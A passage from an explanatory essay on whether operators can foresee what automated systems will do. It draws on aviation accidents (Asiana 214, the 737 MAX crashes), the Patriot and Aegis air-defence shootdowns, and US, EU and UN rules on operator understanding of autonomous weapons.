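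Another of their rules is to prefer continuous graphs for complex and uncertain situations, and icons or pop-up messages for simpler ones. A graph of the cave drone's battery charge would let the operator see the charge approaching the level at which the drone flies home, while a warning icon might appear only when the charge reached that level.

Jalaeian and colleagues drew these rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of trials with practitioners. Eight people used an early version to assess five designs, and another thirteen used a later version to assess two technologies each. The trials tested whether practitioners could understand and apply the rules. They did not compare operators whose displays followed the rules with operators whose displays broke them, so they don't show that the rules help operators predict what a system will do.

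### When there is no time to read

An accurate forecast is useless if the operator reads it too late. The Volvo drivers had only a few seconds to act, whereas a ship's navigator often has more time to study the system's reasoning. A small delay that was acceptable in an experiment on one of these jobs may not be acceptable in another.

Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that time pressure, unpredictable surroundings and the number of things to track limit how much a display can usefully convey. They propose that agents switch to a simpler description when there is too much to follow. In their example, a software navigator directs a human driver to a series of locations. When there are only a few, it shows each one and the planned order. When new ones arrive too quickly for the driver to follow, it shows the next location exactly and the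 rest only as areas of higher or lower density.

The driver would then know the next move but could no longer predict the whole route. Scali and Macredie had not yet tested the idea when they published it. They expect it to work only if the driver has practised with both kinds of map.

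## Accident investigations and the record of weapons in service

Accident investigators study operators whose wrong predictions led to deaths, whereas people in an experiment usually lose nothing when they misjudge a machine. Investigators can often reconstruct the operators' predictions in detail. An airliner's recorders store the settings the pilots chose, what the automation did, and what the crew said to each other. If the pilots survive, investigators can also ask them what they expected.

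### A throttle that stayed where the pilot left it

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot had a "faulty mental model" of the automation.

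According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the captain had 9,684 flying hours but had flown the 777 for only 33.5 hours since finishing simulator training. The captain beside him was instructing for the first time. The day was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service. Five miles from the runway, the plane was about 400 feet too high.

The pilot then made two wrong predictions within ten seconds, and the second of them led to the crash.

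| Seconds before impact | Event | What the autothrottle did | What the pilot expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Pilot selects "flight level change" to descend faster | Added power to climb | Less power |
| 77 | Pilot has switched off the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle | Entered "hold" mode and stopped moving the throttles | It would take over again when he let go |
| 35 | Speed falls to the target of 137 knots | Nothing | It would add power to keep the speed at 137 knots |

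The first mistake was probably a lapse of memory. Flight level change takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the pilots have dialled in. Less than a minute earlier, the pilot had dialled in 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already well below that. William Bramble of the NTSB thought the pilot had forgotten the setting (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*).

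The second mistake came from a false belief about the autothrottle. The pilot told investigators he thought it would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would resume control after he overrode it by hand. He also expected it to add power if the aircraft became dangerously slow, as a similar protection does on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain. The 777 has a feature like that, but it does not work in hold mode. The word "HOLD" appeared on the main flight display with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

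The false belief made no difference for about forty seconds. The aircraft was too fast, so idle power was right whether or not the autothrottle was working. The aircraft then passed through 500 feet at exactly the target speed, which could easily have made the autothrottle appear to be working. After that, the aircraft stopped behaving as the pilot expected. The instructor pushed the throttles forward 28 seconds later, too late for the engines to produce enough power before the aircraft hit the wall. The NTSB's tests indicated that adding power about four seconds sooner would probably have avoided the impact.

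The pilots' expectations of the autothrottle mattered even though the airspeed was on the display in front of them, because what people expect affects where they look. Bramble estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the flying pilot at least 24, and he attributed much of the delay to their belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. Both men were also tired and busy. The investigator Roger Cox argues in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the crew's first priority should have been to correct the aircraft's speed and path, whatever the autothrottle was doing.

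### How many others would have been surprised

The NTSB's investigators asked four of the airline's instructor captains what the autothrottle would do after a pilot pulled the throttles back in this situation. This was in effect a small forward simulation test. Two instructors correctly said that the autothrottle would go into hold mode and stay there, one said that the throttles would advance again when the pilot let go, and one did not know. Albright reproduces these answers from the full report.

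That probably overstates what instructors knew before the crash, because the crash gave them good reason to look it up. One instructor correctly said that hold mode gave no protection against low speed, but admitted that he had learned this only after the accident.

The airline's training had done little to correct the misunderstanding. Cox found that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception and that the airline's training slides left it out. The simulator session showed the low-speed protection working, but not the conditions in which it wouldn't work. One ground instructor had met the exception three times in flight and warned his students about it, reportedly including the accident pilot. If so, the pilot had either forgotten the warning or failed to connect it with what he was doing, like the 737 pilots who did not apply what they knew in the simulator.

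The instructor called the exception an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed it deliberately so that pilots could adjust the power without switching the autothrottle off. In a statement on the report, Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, described a government test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 who was alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787, which has much the same autothrottle, did not maintain its speed. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals but not to the 777's. According to FlightGlobal, Sumwalt told the board's hearing that he did not think the crew's competence was the issue.

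The airline's usual routine may have helped keep pilots from noticing the exception. On a visual approach, its pilots usually switched off both flight directors, the displays that show a pilot how to steer, and then switched one back on. When both are off at once and the autopilot is also off, the autothrottle returns to controlling speed. A pilot who held the same false belief but followed this routine would therefore have seen the autothrottle behave as he expected. On this flight, the instructor left his own flight director on.

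The NTSB recommended better training and a simpler design. It also wanted a low-speed warning that accounted for the aircraft's height and the time the engines need to produce power. The existing alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact because its designers had intended it for cruising flight, where a crew has more height to spare.

### The same expectation in other cockpits

In *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State* (2016), Sathya Silva and John Hansman of MIT looked for a pattern across eleven cases of confusion about automation. They define divergence as a mismatch, large enough to affect the outcome, between what an operator assumes about a system's state and its real state. Eight of the cases involved autothrottles, and in the other three the crew flew a working aircraft into the ground.

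For each case, they asked where the person had failed to process information. A pilot might not receive a cue, might receive it without noticing, or might notice it and draw the wrong conclusion. Their 2015 article on the autothrottle cases also compared when the crew's assumption stopped matching reality, when the crew realised this, and whether they still had time to recover. The timing matters because a crew with a false belief can still avoid a crash if they realise the mistake early enough.

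The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam, which killed nine people, resembles that of Asiana 214 in this respect. A faulty altimeter indicated that the Boeing 737 was already at ground level, so the autothrottle cut the power for touchdown while the autopilot kept flying the approach. Safety researcher Sidney Dekker's human factors report for the Dutch investigation describes one part of the automation as landing while the other was still flying. The crew were surprised that the automation had not been maintaining their speed, and they noticed too late to recover.

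Here too, the crew at first wanted low power. Air traffic controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway late and high, so it had to slow down and descend at the same time. The pilots had no reason to question idle throttles until the aircraft became too slow.

But the two crews would have needed different knowledge. The Asiana pilot needed to know a rule about how a mode normally worked, which he could in principle have learned from a manual. The Turkish crew needed to know how a single faulty instrument would affect two parts of the automation differently, and a list of what each mode does when everything is working would not have told them that. Dekker thought that training across the industry did not give pilots an adequate mental model of how the automation worked or how subtle failures would affect it.

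Silva and Hansman chose cases because confusion had occurred in them, so the figure of eight out of eleven cannot be used to estimate how often autothrottles confuse pilots. Their cases do show that the expectation behind Asiana 214 was not limited to one pilot, airline or type of aircraft.

### A function that pilots had not been told about

The Asiana pilot could have read about hold mode in his manual, but Boeing's manual for the 737 MAX did not describe the function that helped bring down two of the aircraft. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

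The function was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose more prone to rise in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the tailplane to push the nose down. It activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up, and a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

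On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Soon after take-off, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It stopped whenever a pilot used the switches on the control wheel to raise the nose, and started again five seconds after the pilot let go. The captain countered it more than twenty times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

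Pilots did have a checklist for a tailplane that moved by itself, which included using two switches to cut off its electric motor. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise the problem within a few seconds and respond, without needing to know what had caused it. There is some evidence for that view, because a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before, used the switches, and landed safely at their destination.

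But that crew also misunderstood what had happened. The captain reported afterwards that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction. Speed trim is an older function that also moves the tailplane, and it was the closest match he knew for the strange behaviour. His report did not mention that he had used the cutoff switches, and the next crew took off without that information.

In a September 2019 report, the NTSB identified a weakness in Boeing's test of its assumption. Boeing had put test pilots in a simulator and moved the tailplane, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would make MCAS move it by mistake. A real crew would also have had a shaking control column and warnings about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. The tailplane also kept stopping, whereas most pilots would have practised for continuous movement.

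The gap in pilots' knowledge arose because Boeing chose to leave MCAS out of their manual. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to do so in 2016, and the FAA agreed. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had wanted to avoid any need for simulator training. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

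The second crash weakens the argument that a paragraph about MCAS in the manual would have solved the problem. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA sent airlines a description of the symptoms and a reminder of the checklist, and Boeing then told them about MCAS by name. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut power to the tailplane's motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tailplane's manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but thought that Ethiopia's investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew had managed the aircraft, including its speed.

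Boeing eventually taught pilots about MCAS and changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once each time the nose rises too far, and never overpower the pilot. Most of these changes reduce what a pilot needs to predict, so forgetting about the new MCAS is much less dangerous than not knowing about the old one was.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system of radars and missiles for shooting down aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it recommends targets and a person decides whether to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

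The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published an unclassified summary of its investigation. Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The Board noted that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had been "trained to trust the system's software". In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

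The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado explains how Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The software identified these missiles by their flight path and speed, using criteria broad enough to cover many types from around the world, most of which Iraq did not have. The Tornado met these criteria as it descended towards its base. Its identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer Patriot's electronic query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had covered generic threats rather than the ones in Iraq, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

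The crew knew how to operate Patriot but not when it was likely to make errors. Patriot can mistake a friendly aircraft coming down to land for a missile, and the label may change if the crew waits. This would have been useful functional knowledge, short enough to remember, and the crew could have learned it without understanding the classification software.

The loss of the F/A-18 involved a different kind of surprise, the mode confusion that Rushby's program was built to find in autopilots. *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre's history of autonomous weapons, describes how a Patriot unit saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and received an order to bring its launchers to "ready". The order was only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. In the other mode, a person would still have had to decide whether to fire.

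### Why the label was less trustworthy in Iraq

Patriot's designers built it for large missile attacks, in which a crew would have no time to check each target. In thirty days of fighting in Iraq, it engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

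Patriot's error rate for the same two mistakes depends heavily on the denominator. It shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, based on a total of 41,000. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory instead gives a rate of 18 per cent, or two out of eleven engagements. A crew deciding whether to fire needs a figure closer to the second, because the system has already classified their target as a missile. If Iraq had launched 200 missiles within Patriot's reach and the system had made the same two mistakes, the rate per engagement would have been about 1 per cent.

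How much a crew should have trusted Patriot's label therefore depended on the mix of aircraft and missiles in the sky as well as on the software. A crew could have known the exact error rate per aircraft and still trusted the label too much by overlooking how few real missiles there were. The 18 per cent figure counts only the targets Patriot fired at, so it excludes any false labels that crews saw and correctly ignored.

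Crews also had little other information to check the label against. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the links between Patriot and other radars were weak. The Defense Science Board said a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Crews lacked context as well as understanding of the system, so better training would have fixed only part of the problem.

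The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it protected, and none of them caused damage or loss of life. For future wars, the Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

### What Patriot crews had practised

An Army briefing from 2003 gives training as one reason for the crews' difficulties. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers controlling Patriot units had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. This emphasis was understandable because Patriot had become famous for its use against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. But it meant that crews practised with the missiles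 the automation was built to engage and seldom with the aircraft it might misclassify as missiles.

John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, helped assess the shootdowns for the Army. In a 2017 report published by the think tank CNAS, he argues that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right. He criticised training that consisted largely of routine drills, which teach a crew to carry out the system's recommendations quickly but not to judge whether they are sensible. He also thought the Army was wrong to treat automation as a reason to need less expertise. Once the machine handles the ordinary cases, the operator has to catch the unusual ones, which takes more knowledge of the machine.

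Hawley doubted that simply putting a person back in charge would fix this. People are poor at watching a system for long periods in which nothing goes wrong and then intervening correctly within seconds. Someone who approves all of the system's recommendations has formal control but may add very little.

The Army was slow to solve the training problem. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for testing weapons, reported that a 2013 trial of newer Patriot software showed that training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements. Trials of two earlier versions had shown the same.

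### The Aegis comparison

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea and can also fire automatically. Scharre visited an Aegis training centre and got the impression that its crews thought about automation differently. Before a mission, they write and test "doctrine" statements, which are rules specifying what kinds of target the system may engage, where, and with how much human approval. The captain authorises these rules. Crews can choose among several degrees of automation, and can keep a switch set to physically prevent firing until they want to allow it.

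Patriot crews mostly had to learn their system's rules, whereas an Aegis crew writes some of the rules itself and so has to think through what the system will do in particular cases. If Scharre is right, this is an unusually good way to gain functional knowledge, because testing a rule against imagined targets is in effect a forward simulation. Writing rules doesn't help with errors in how the radar or software classifies a target, because no doctrine statement controls classification.

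Scharre's comparison of Aegis and Patriot crews is suggestive but not a fair test. He already knew how each system had performed in 2003, and the crews differ in rank, experience, time spent together and surroundings, as well as in how they set up the automation. Nobody knows how an Aegis crew would have performed in a Patriot battery with a broken identification system and a weak connection to headquarters.

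In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's recordings showed that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported it as a fighter descending towards them. The main display did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. The crew distrusted or misread correct information from the system, which is nearly the reverse of what happened with Patriot.

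### Whether operators understand less than they used to

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that these cases belong to a longer trend. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they combined a survey of air defence technology with studies of four sets of incidents: the Iran Air shootdown, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. The survey, published separately as the *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021), covers 28 systems, from ships' guns to defences against long-range missiles. For each system, they recorded what it automates and what it leaves to a person.

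Bode and Watts conclude that automation has gradually turned operators from people who find and choose targets into people who supervise a machine doing so. The operator's remaining task can look as small as pressing a button or deciding not to, but it requires judging within seconds the result of a process the operator did not see. They think a person can do this meaningfully only with a functional understanding of how the system chooses targets (including its known weaknesses), enough knowledge of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's choice. They argue that operators often lack all three, and that decades of use have made this reduced role seem normal without anyone openly deciding that it should be.

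The Tehran case shows how a small gap in an operator's knowledge can lead to a fatal mistake. According to Iran, a crew had moved its missile launcher and failed to realign it with north, leaving it off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction, and the crew shot it down, killing 176 people. The crew could have understood the system well in general and still been misled because they didn't know it was misaligned that morning. The 2014 case is much less informative about prediction, because nobody has established what the crew who fired believed they were shooting at.

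In a second study, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts applied a similar method to weapons that circle over an area before diving onto a target. They catalogued 24 types and examined their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Most manufacturers say that a person approves each strike, but Bode and Watts found that many of these weapons can find and track targets automatically, and that some manufacturers hint that their weapons can attack without approval. They worry that operators may be approving targets they have no independent way to check.

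Armies keep the details of autonomous weapons secret, so the catalogues rely on public material such as manufacturers' brochures, specialist publications and news reports. Makers may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to sell it, or play it down to avoid criticism. A brochure can indicate what a weapon does by itself, but not how well its operators understand it. The claim that operators' understanding has shrunk therefore rests mainly on the incidents and on general research into automation. Testing it directly would require comparable measurements of operators' understanding from several decades, which nobody seems to have made.

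### The case that these systems have worked acceptably

Many governments and armed forces regard automated air defences as an established and acceptable use of autonomy. At United Nations talks, the United States has cited such defensive weapons as examples of autonomy that protects people. A missile may leave a ship's crew only seconds to respond, so the crew often has no realistic way to defend the ship without an automatic system. Dozens of navies and armies have kept such systems for decades, with few known disasters.

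Errors have also occurred in defences that depended on human judgement. In July 1943, American gunners shot down 23 of 144 transport aircraft carrying their own side's paratroops to Sicily. The gunners understood their weapons well but misidentified the aircraft, and knowing more about the guns would not have prevented the mistake.

This is a good argument against blaming automation for every such tragedy, but it doesn't quite answer Bode and Watts. A long record of few accidents is evidence that the systems usually have acceptable effects in the conditions where navies and armies have used them. Those conditions have often been easy, such as open sea with no friendly aircraft nearby, or long periods with nothing to shoot at. We also can't tell from the record whether operators could predict what their system would do or never had to.

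### What accident reports leave out

Investigators know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The Asiana approach was unstable at 500 feet, and the airline's rules required the crew to abandon it. But crews continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to landing, according to industry statistics that the NTSB cited. Nearly all of those crews presumably land safely, and investigators do not interview them about their mental models.

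Interviews after a crash have a similar problem. The Asiana pilot's account of what he believed about the autothrottle is plausible, and other pilots shared the belief, but he gave it after learning that the autothrottle had not maintained his speed. He also could not remember whether he had pressed the button for flight level change. When the operators died, as in both MAX crashes, investigators have to infer what they expected from control inputs and recorded speech.

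Accidents also tend to have several causes, so a report can't show how much any one of them contributed. The NTSB listed four elements in the probable cause of the Asiana crash and five contributing factors, including fatigue and a first-time instructor's inadequate supervision. The crew might have noticed the falling speed if they had been rested, even with the same false belief, or if they had known about hold mode, even while just as tired. The Defense Science Board said it often lacked the data to establish exactly what had gone wrong with Patriot.

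Above all, there is no count of correct predictions to compare with the wrong ones. Airlines collect data from ordinary flights, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), made up of regulators and industry, used operational data as well as accidents to study cockpit automation. According to Cox, the group found that automation had contributed significantly to safety for many years, although pilots sometimes relied on it too much. But these data, like the recordings of Tesla owners, mostly show what people did rather than what they expected.

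## What rules require operators to understand, and the dispute over how much

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had trained on the system, but not in recognising its false alarms. A rule that only required training would not have changed that. The main rules and draft rules on autonomous systems usually also specify, in a few general words, what operators should know. But they don't require anyone to test this knowledge by asking operators to predict what the system will do.

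### The American and European rules

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That requirement doesn't specify what they need to know to judge well.

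The directive is more specific about interfaces and training. A weapon's interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show them the weapon's status. Training must ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to interfere with it.

Knowing a system's capabilities and limitations is functional knowledge. "Functioning" is ambiguous, because an instructor could teach it by explaining how a missile's seeker works or when the missile will attack. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how engineers developed it. This comes close to requiring structural knowledge, but the relevant personnel might be engineers and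 testers rather than the people who fire the weapon.

The directive may soon change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

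Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends), and override or stop the system. These duties start in December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Military systems are exempt, and cars and airliners come mainly under their own safety laws, so Article 14 will not directly protect most of the pilots and drivers in the studies described earlier.

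Article 14 also calls for functional knowledge. Article 13 supports it by requiring instructions that state how accurate the system was in tests and which known circumstances could make it less accurate. For example, the instructions for hiring software might warn that it often misreads CVs laid out in two columns. A recruiter who knows this can predict some of its mistakes without knowing how it ranks people. But the provider only has to make such understanding possible. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, and Article 14 doesn't require a test of whether they can recognise the CVs that the system is likely to misread.

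### How the United Nations text changed

Countries discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a set of elements for a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a few countries can remove a phrase that most others want.

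The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called on countries to use testing, and guidance and training for operators and their commanders, to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". Another passage called for understandable interfaces and for training in what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances where people expect to use it. The knowledge the draft called for is functional, and is roughly what the Patriot crew lacked.

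The draft did not use the words predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January pointed out that some of this language was missing. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in March that people can't adequately understand a weapon's effects without these four qualities. The words were back in the text by July but were later removed.

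| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Countries should ensure that capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood" |
| July 2026 | Much the same, and the functions that choose and attack targets should also be "adequately predictable and reliable", with further requirements for traceability and explainability |
| August 2026 (chair's suggestions) | "Adequately" removed, and predictability extended to the weapon's effects |
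| 3 September 2026 | Countries should ensure that the weapon "can be understood"; explainability no longer on a par with the other three |
| 4 September 2026 (adopted) | All four terms removed; use and anticipated effects still have to be ones that people can understand |

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the change from "are understood" to "can be understood" by saying that understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of machine-made transcripts of the meetings. That is true, but the new wording removes much of the requirement's practical value. Pilots could have understood the Boeing 777's hold mode, since it followed fixed rules, but only two of the four instructors whom investigators questioned after the San Francisco crash could correctly say what it would do.

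Human Rights Watch reported that the four terms had been removed and said that Russia and the United States had weakened the text by insisting on changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the adopted measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". The provisions on training probably survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions and the United States objected to one of them mainly because it repeated others.

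In November 2026 the convention's Review Conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. The conference did not agree to start negotiating a treaty, which the Red Cross (ICRC) and many countries had wanted.

The next table compares what the texts call for.

| Text | What people should understand | Kind of knowledge | How the text tries to achieve this |
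|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions | Mainly functional, with some structural knowledge for "relevant personnel" | Training, testing and a clear interface |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Relevant capacities and limitations, and how to interpret the output | Functional | Design, instructions and competent overseers |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects | Functional | Testing, training and a clear interface |
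| UN text adopted in September 2026 | Use and anticipated effects in different circumstances | Functional | Measures that make understanding possible |

None of these rules clearly requires an operator to know how the machine works internally. The dispute in Geneva was mainly about how much functional knowledge someone must have, and whether the law already requires it.

### Foreseeing the effects of an attack

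The Red Cross starts from the law of war, which requires a person who plans an attack to aim it at a military target, take feasible precautions, and not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate. These are judgements about the future, so a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do has no basis for weighing the harm against the advantage.

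The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore called for keeping the ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ICRC considered the four disputed terms part of putting that ban into practice. The campaign organisation Article 36 likewise holds that people can't meaningfully control a weapon they don't sufficiently understand.

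Pakistan's delegate gave perhaps the clearest defence of the four terms. The delegate argued that commanders need a weapon to be predictable and reliable to judge its effects before an attack, and that investigators need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible if the attack goes wrong. On this view, a technical log that only an engineer can read is useful even if it doesn't help the operator predict what the weapon will do next.

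According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, the American delegate replied that there should not be "an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because the law of war contains no such norm. The United States instead proposed that countries, as appropriate, test weapons so that people could understand their capabilities, limitations and effects and use them within the existing rules on attacks.

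The United States is right that no general rule obliges a gunner to study ballistics, but the law already depends indirectly on knowledge. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. If nobody has a duty to learn about a weapon, a commander who knows less about it may find it easier to argue that the deaths it caused were unforeseeable. The duty to take precautions limits that excuse but doesn't specify what a commander must know about a weapon's software.

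The American wording also leaves most of the work to testers. Tests can establish a weapon's average error rate, but an operator has to decide about a single attack at a particular time and place. Someone has to tell the operator which conditions make the weapon less reliable, and the operator has to remember and recognise them.

The Red Cross argues on the assumption that people who know more about a weapon can foresee its effects better. The experiments and accidents support this when people know where the weapon fails, but give much less support to the idea that understanding the weapon is enough to foresee its effects. For example, the crew that shot down an airliner near Tehran may have known its missile system well but not known that the launcher was misaligned.

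Networks make this harder, because it may not be clear which system the operator is supposed to understand. The adopted UN text describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this combination can change with the circumstances. One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and a third machine may attack it. A crew could be very well trained on its own launcher and know nothing about the sensor that sent it a target.

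Some of the disagreement was over the word "predictable". Russia said it did not understand what the terms meant or how countries would apply them, and the United Arab Emirates said they had no agreed definition. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn. Requiring predictable effects rather than predictable actions would partly address Turkey's objection. Australia and Singapore preferred to restore a word such as "adequately", according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. That wording avoids an impossible standard but leaves each country to decide what is adequate.

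"Traceable" caused similar confusion, because the delegates who supported the word did not all have the same requirement in mind. The chair and Pakistan connected it with holding people accountable. The British delegate said it normally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, which makes it closely related to explainability.

### Whether a weapon should explain its decisions

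In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Wood questions the demand for explainability on practical grounds. Wood argues that the demand is irrelevant to the many autonomous weapons that contain no AI, and easy to satisfy for most of the others because their AI is fairly simple. For opaque systems, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design them and fix their faults, while soldiers benefit more from learning to work with a system as a team. Explainability might even do harm by giving users the impression that a system is less likely to make mistakes.

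Wood presents this as a caution against expecting too much from explanations, not as an argument against having them. Many of the experiments support that caution. Most of the explanations that Hase and Bansal tested did not clearly help people predict a classifier's output. Seeing the apartment-pricing formula made busy participants worse at correcting its worst mistake, although the formula had helped the researchers find that mistake.

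Some evidence supports the other side. In Wright's convoy experiment, giving people a short reason for the advice made them less likely to accept bad advice when they had no other way to check it. A soldier who receives a target from a distant sensor may also have no other way to check it.

A stronger reply to Wood is that explanations can help operators who never see them. Suppose an engineer finds that a weapon's software recognises trucks partly by their shadows. The engineer can warn crews not to rely on it near sunset, which gives them functional knowledge that nobody might have found without looking inside the system. The British delegate's proposal would have allowed for this, because it called for outputs to be explainable to people making decisions about a weapon's development as well as its use. This is a good reason to require explainability from manufacturers, but not to teach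 operators much neural network theory.

Wood's alternative also depends on what soldiers encounter in training exercises. Beggiato's drivers began to forget the limits they never encountered, and soldiers who train with a reliable weapon may similarly learn little about its failures unless their trainers stage some.

### Limiting a weapon so that there is less to understand

Armies can also make a weapon's effects easier to foresee by restricting what it can do. The December draft listed limits on the types of target, the length of the operation, the area, and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. The American directive similarly requires a weapon to complete an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions or, if it can't, to stop or ask for further instructions.

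Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon wrongly attacks one in every thousand civilian vehicles it examines, and that each mistake is independent of the others. If it spends an hour above a quiet road and examines 20 vehicles, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 2 per cent. If it stays for a day and examines 480, the chance rises to about 38 per cent, even though the operator understands the weapon equally well in both cases.

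One fault can cause several mistakes. If a faulty update makes the weapon classify every bus as a missile launcher, an hour may be long enough for it to attack several. Limiting it to one attack would still allow the first mistake but prevent any more, whatever the cause.

A limit on the type of target gives weaker protection than a limit on time, area or the number of attacks, because it depends on the weapon identifying targets correctly. If a weapon may attack only tanks and it mistakes a tractor for a tank, the limit does not protect the tractor. Patriot had the same weakness when it classified friendly aircraft as missiles. Limits on time and on the number of attacks work even if the weapon misidentifies its targets, and so does a limit on area, as long as the weapon's navigation is accurate.

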